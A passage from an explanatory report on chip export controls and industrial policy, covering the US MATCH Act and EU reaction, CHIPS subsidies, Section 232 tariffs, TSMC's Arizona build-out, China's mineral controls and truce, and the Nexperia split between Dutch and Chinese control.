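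At the end of November, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that major EU countries and the European Commission supported the Dutch, and that Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

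The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU retaliated by extending it to American controls on chipmaking tools, ASML would have to break either European or American law. ASML depends too heavily on American suppliers and customers to disobey American rules, so European governments might prefer a response that targets American companies.

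### The vote in Congress

In June, Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day deadline and required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools and factories to restrict. Some later reports, including Xinhua's in November, still gave the deadline as 150 days.

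On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the defence bill released on 8 December included it.

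Chris McGuire, the former official who warned about front companies, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that can now go to China, and that the House could vote that week.

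The controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed helped the chip measures. On the day the defence bill came out, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China. Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to try one last time to stop the MATCH Act, before either chamber had held its final vote on the combined bill.

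### Does pressure lead to alignment or redesign?

American pressure has worked fairly well so far, at least for advanced tools. The Dutch government stopped the EUV sale after the Trump administration began pressing it in 2018. Japan and the Netherlands announced new controls within nine months of the October 2022 American rules. The Dutch extended their licensing to more DUV machines about eleven months after BIS had claimed authority over some of them. That last step also benefited the Netherlands, because ASML could apply to the Dutch government for its licences instead of the American government.

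Pressure alone may not have been enough in these cases, because the Dutch and Japanese governments had security concerns of their own and agreed to narrower restrictions than the MATCH Act would impose. Pressure may work less well for older tools if allies think a ban has little security value. A government could then adopt the required rule but approve many licences. The amended bill counts lenient licensing as a weakening of controls, but American officials would have to find out how allies were deciding individual cases.

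The risk that allied companies will design out American parts varies by company. ASML would find it very hard to escape American jurisdiction. Its DUV machines use light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes competing light sources, but switching to them would not be enough under the one-chip test. ASML's EUV machines also depend on work in San Diego, and they are worth far more to the company than the freedom to sell older machines to China.

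American companies that make simpler components have more reason to worry. A Japanese toolmaker designing a new machine might choose a Japanese power supply over an American one. This would bring no immediate benefit while the one-chip test applied, but the MATCH Act would expire after five years, and a future government might drop the test and return to counting American content. American component suppliers could then lose orders, as happened in the satellite industry, and trade figures for finished machines would not show the loss.

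American pressure will probably lead the Netherlands and Japan to add controls on advanced tools in the next few years, because their toolmakers still need American technology. For older tools, the United States would probably get more lasting cooperation by negotiating a shorter list of restricted tools and accepting some of the cost itself. CNAS points out that Washington is asking allied companies to give up Chinese revenue while letting American companies sell some AI chips in China. The defence bill's proposed 18-month ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would partly address that complaint. An agreed list would also protect American component makers, because toolmakers would need a licence from The Hague or Tokyo whether or not their machines contained American parts.

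## How do subsidies, tariffs and Chinese countermeasures affect where firms build?

A company choosing a site for a chip factory weighs export controls along with grants, taxes, tariffs and the supply of materials. The US government uses subsidies and tariffs to attract factories to the United States, but its export controls can make production elsewhere more attractive. China controls supplies of minerals that chipmakers and their equipment suppliers need, and it has started to use them as leverage in its dispute with the United States.

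### American subsidies and their limits on China

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 offered chipmakers grants, loans and a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a new American factory and its machines. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for factories that begin construction by the end of 2026 and enter service after 2025. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

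The tax credit is usually worth more than the grant. In 2024 NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, proposed a grant of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's factories in Arizona. According to NIST, the final agreement covered three factories and $65 billion of private investment, so the grant came to about 10% of the cost. A 25% credit would be worth about $16 billion if all the spending qualified.

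A company that takes a grant accepts limits on its factories in China for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023, it may not add factory space that raises the capacity of an advanced Chinese plant by more than 5%, or of a plant making older chips by more than 10%. It may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. If the company breaks these limits, the department can reclaim the whole grant. The tax credit has a similar ten-year condition.

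These limits cover expansion that export controls might miss, because they apply even if a company equips a new plant in China with Japanese machines that need no American licence. But they bind only companies that accepted American grants, and they matter most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which also have large memory plants in China.

### How much more does an American factory cost?

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that a new factory in the United States would cost about 30% more to build and run over ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to other governments' incentives. The association was campaigning for American subsidies at the time.

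Later estimates are lower, though they measure different things. In March 2025 Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. The gap is small because machines account for most of the cost, and their price is much the same everywhere. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said a few months later that the company's chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. Customers pay part of the difference. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that its prices depend on where the chips are made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

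A rough calculation shows whether the subsidies can close even the larger gap. Suppose a factory would cost $30 billion over ten years in Taiwan and 30% more, or $39 billion, in the United States. If $20 billion of the American total goes on the building and machines, the company gets back:

35% × $20 billion + 10% × $20 billion = $9 billion

The tax credit and a grant at TSMC's rate would together just cover the difference. A company without a grant would still be $2 billion short, and new projects will soon be ineligible for the credit.

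### The chip tariffs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department investigates their effect on national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. President Trump used it in January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced processors, including the H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

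The tariff now in force exempts chips for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid hardly any of the tariff on them. The tariff therefore gives TSMC little reason to make its American customers' AI chips in Arizona.

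The threat of a wider tariff has probably had more influence. A review that could end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government planned a broad chip tariff and would exempt companies that committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In early December Trump was still warning that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

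Korean companies also face pressure from a separate trade case. The US Trade Representative has proposed duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods, partly because two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. But the proposal leaves out chips, including DRAM, because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

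### What Taiwan promised and what TSMC has built

Taiwan made a deal under this pressure in January 2026. Its companies committed to at least $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan pledged at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*.

In return, the United States promised relief from chip tariffs. According to the Commerce Department's summary of the deal, a Taiwanese company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once it is finished. A company planning to make 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

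The headline totals count some money twice. The $250 billion includes $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025, according to Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026). In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion, bringing its own total to $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging plants (NIST). Wei mentioned the July increase again at a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, and Trump announced a new total of $365 billion. TSMC then said its investment "remains US$265 billion", but a White House official repeated the higher figure (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)).

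Most of the planned factories have yet to open. TSMC's first Arizona factory has produced chips in volume since late 2024. The second is built, and TSMC is installing machines there and expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. Work on the fifth phase began with a ceremony on 4 December. An advanced packaging plant should open by 2029, the Heritage Foundation reports. Until more packaging capacity opens in the United States, most AI processors made in Arizona will have to go to Asia to be joined to their memory.

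TSMC is also expanding faster at home than abroad. 张 reports that over the next few years the company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six in other countries, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. American policy has given TSMC a large second base, but the company is still centred in Taiwan.

### Where American policies pull against each other

Export controls give TSMC no particular reason to avoid making AI chips in Arizona. The chips are subject to American rules wherever TSMC makes them, so the company loses no Chinese sales by moving production there. Subsidies and tariffs can therefore influence where it builds without export controls offsetting their effect.

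Toolmakers face a harder choice, because American export rules cover every machine made in the United States but only some of those made in Malaysia. Tariffs can add to the advantage of building abroad. If an American toolmaker imports a $1 million assembly from Japan and pays a 15% duty, its machine costs $150,000 more than the same machine built in Malaysia. Companies can often reclaim US duty on parts that are later exported in a finished product, but they cannot reclaim the Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium.

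Tariffs also offset part of the aid to chipmakers. If a new factory needs $14 billion of machines and imports half of them, a 10% tariff on the imports would cost $700 million, a tenth of the $7 billion tax credit in the earlier example. In August 2026 Trump signed a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the raw material of both solar panels and silicon wafers (Yonhap's *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026)). To the extent that it applies to wafers for chips, the tariff raises costs in Arizona but not in Taiwan.

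Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York for flash memory, which stores data in phones and data centres. It would go ahead only if the United States licensed more chipmaking tools for SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, China, because it wanted the extra Chinese revenue to help pay for construction. BIS had already said that it did not intend to license expansion at Korean firms' plants in China. On 4 December 2026, still without the licences, Solidigm dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

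Besides the missing licences, one of Reuters' sources blamed the withdrawal on a slowdown in the flash market, where prices fell in November and analysts expect a glut in 2027. A county official who explained the withdrawal also mentioned the deadline for a 35% tax credit (China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026)). The credit could have been worth almost $16 billion to Solidigm, but only if construction had started by the end of the month. If the company doubted the market, the missing licences may have been a convenient explanation for withdrawing.

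Still, the plan shows why a government cannot set the two policies separately. Washington could have approved the tools and accepted more advanced memory production in China. It withheld them, which kept the control intact but gave up some of its influence over where SK Hynix builds next. SK Hynix is going ahead with a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which does not depend on Dalian. Lee reports that the plant should start mass production in the second half of 2029.

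### China's controls on minerals

China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and a large share of its germanium and rare earths. Chipmakers use gallium in power and radio chips, and germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Manufacturers use rare earths to make strong magnets for precise electric motors, including the motors in chipmaking tools.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned most sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It also barred exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

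China's export controls on materials give foreign companies a reason to move production into China. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that several car makers were considering having electric motors made there, or sending American motors there to have the magnets fitted, because magnets needed an export licence but finished motors did not. American controls, by contrast, can push toolmakers out of the United States.

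### A Chinese rule on the American model

On 9 October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over certain goods made in other countries, using methods borrowed from the American rules.

| Method | American version | Chinese version of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content | Foreign goods with more than 25% controlled American content for most destinations; any amount for some machines | Certain foreign goods, such as magnets, with at least 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value |
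| Technology used | Foreign goods made with specified American technology | Foreign goods made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making |
| Ownership | The Affiliates Rule's 50% test | A 50% test for subsidiaries of listed companies |

China's threshold was so low that a foreign magnet worth $1,000 would have needed a licence from Beijing if it contained $1 of Chinese rare earths. China also announced case-by-case review for materials used to make processors of the 14-nanometre generation or finer, or to make the tools that produce them. Beijing could therefore have demanded information about the factories that supply Nvidia, much as BIS does about Chinese buyers.

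The rule on foreign goods was due to take effect on 1 December 2025 but never did, so nobody knows how well China could have enforced it. Tracing tiny amounts of metal through several countries would have been very difficult. China's main threat would have been to cut off a company's supplies, which works only until the company finds another refinery. In the long run the rule, like the American ones, would probably have led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid the controlled input. The damage in the meantime could have been serious, because new mines and refineries take years to open.

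### The truce and its extension

China announced the rule ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which Beijing saw as a major escalation. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce. Each government suspended its new rule for a year from 10 November, and China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. The licences China introduced in April stayed in force.

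When the year ended, both governments extended the arrangement by only two months.

| Suspended measure | Suspension due to end | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth rules of October 2025 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on 16 American organisations | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

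The second row comes from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the last from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The truce never covered China's ban on sales to American military users, which remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

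*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments extended the truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. The truce has since survived a dispute over the American rule on remote access. China threatened countermeasures, but it still extended the suspension of its gallium ban five days after the rule took effect. Beijing may be holding back mineral restrictions for a larger dispute, such as one over the MATCH Act.

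A two-month extension helps a company that needs a shipment of magnets before Christmas, but it does little for one planning a factory that will take three years to build and run for twenty. That company has to allow for both sets of rules coming back.

### Nexperia: one chip company under two governments

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, such as the transistors that control a car's lights and windows. It is based in the Netherlands and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent them to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them into chips, then packaged and tested the chips. About 70% of its shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

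The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia on 29 September 2025. The next day the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over important decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court suspended him a few days later. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

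On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company's European factories could still make wafers, but most of the finished chips could not leave Dongguan. Later that month Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers there, saying the Chinese unit would not pay for them.

Car makers soon ran short of the chips. They cost only a few cents each, but a manufacturer has to test a replacement for months before using it in a car. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, while Volkswagen and others warned of stoppages. China began to allow exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

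Nexperia remained split. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese unit began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and had rebuilt much of its supply chain by September 2026. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim and disputes the amount (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

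A Dutch court has since ordered Wingtech not to interfere in Nexperia, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The officials the court put in charge are looking for investors. Wingtech claims the officials proposed separating the Chinese business, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

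The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks, but the split has lasted more than a year. The rule helped turn a dispute over management into a conflict between governments, though the Dutch government also had its own complaints about Zhang, and China's export ban caused the immediate shortage. A company that had packaged its chips in both China and Malaysia would have suffered much less.

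### What can a company do?

A company that depends on both the United States and China can apply for licences from both, as Samsung and SK Hynix do with BIS. This is the cheapest approach while the governments cooperate, but either government can refuse. Larger stocks of parts let a company keep producing for a while if supply stops. Car makers with a few months' supply of Nexperia chips, for example, could have waited for the exemptions in November 2025.

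A more lasting answer is for a company to run two supply chains, one in China for Chinese customers and another for everyone else. Each needs its own suppliers of wafers and materials and its own packaging plant. The company may also have to split its software and engineering teams between the two, so that controlled technology doesn't pass from one to the other.

The extra cost comes mainly from losing economies of scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one packaging plant costs $300 million a year to run and handles 10 billion chips, or 3 cents a chip. If two smaller plants cost $180 million each and together handle the same number, the cost rises 20% to 3.6 cents a chip. For a transistor that sells for 5 cents, the extra 0.6 cents could wipe out the profit. The $2 billion that Nexperia is claiming in a lawsuit, about as much as its entire revenue in 2024, gives some idea of what a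 hostile separation can cost, although no court has accepted the claim.

Separating a Chinese unit from its parent company also has legal limits. A Chinese factory that uses American machines is still subject to BIS's rules, whoever its customers are. A company that cuts off a Chinese customer to comply with those rules may break Chinese law, because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. The parent also has to give its Chinese unit enough technology and independence to survive alone, which can turn the unit into a competitor.

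It is therefore practical for a company to run separate supply chains inside and outside China for simple chips, which many factories in both places can make. For the most powerful AI chips, a company cannot build an equivalent chain in China at any price, because SMIC cannot match TSMC's processes and Chinese HBM is scarce. Nvidia can have its best chips made in Taiwan or Arizona, but not in China.
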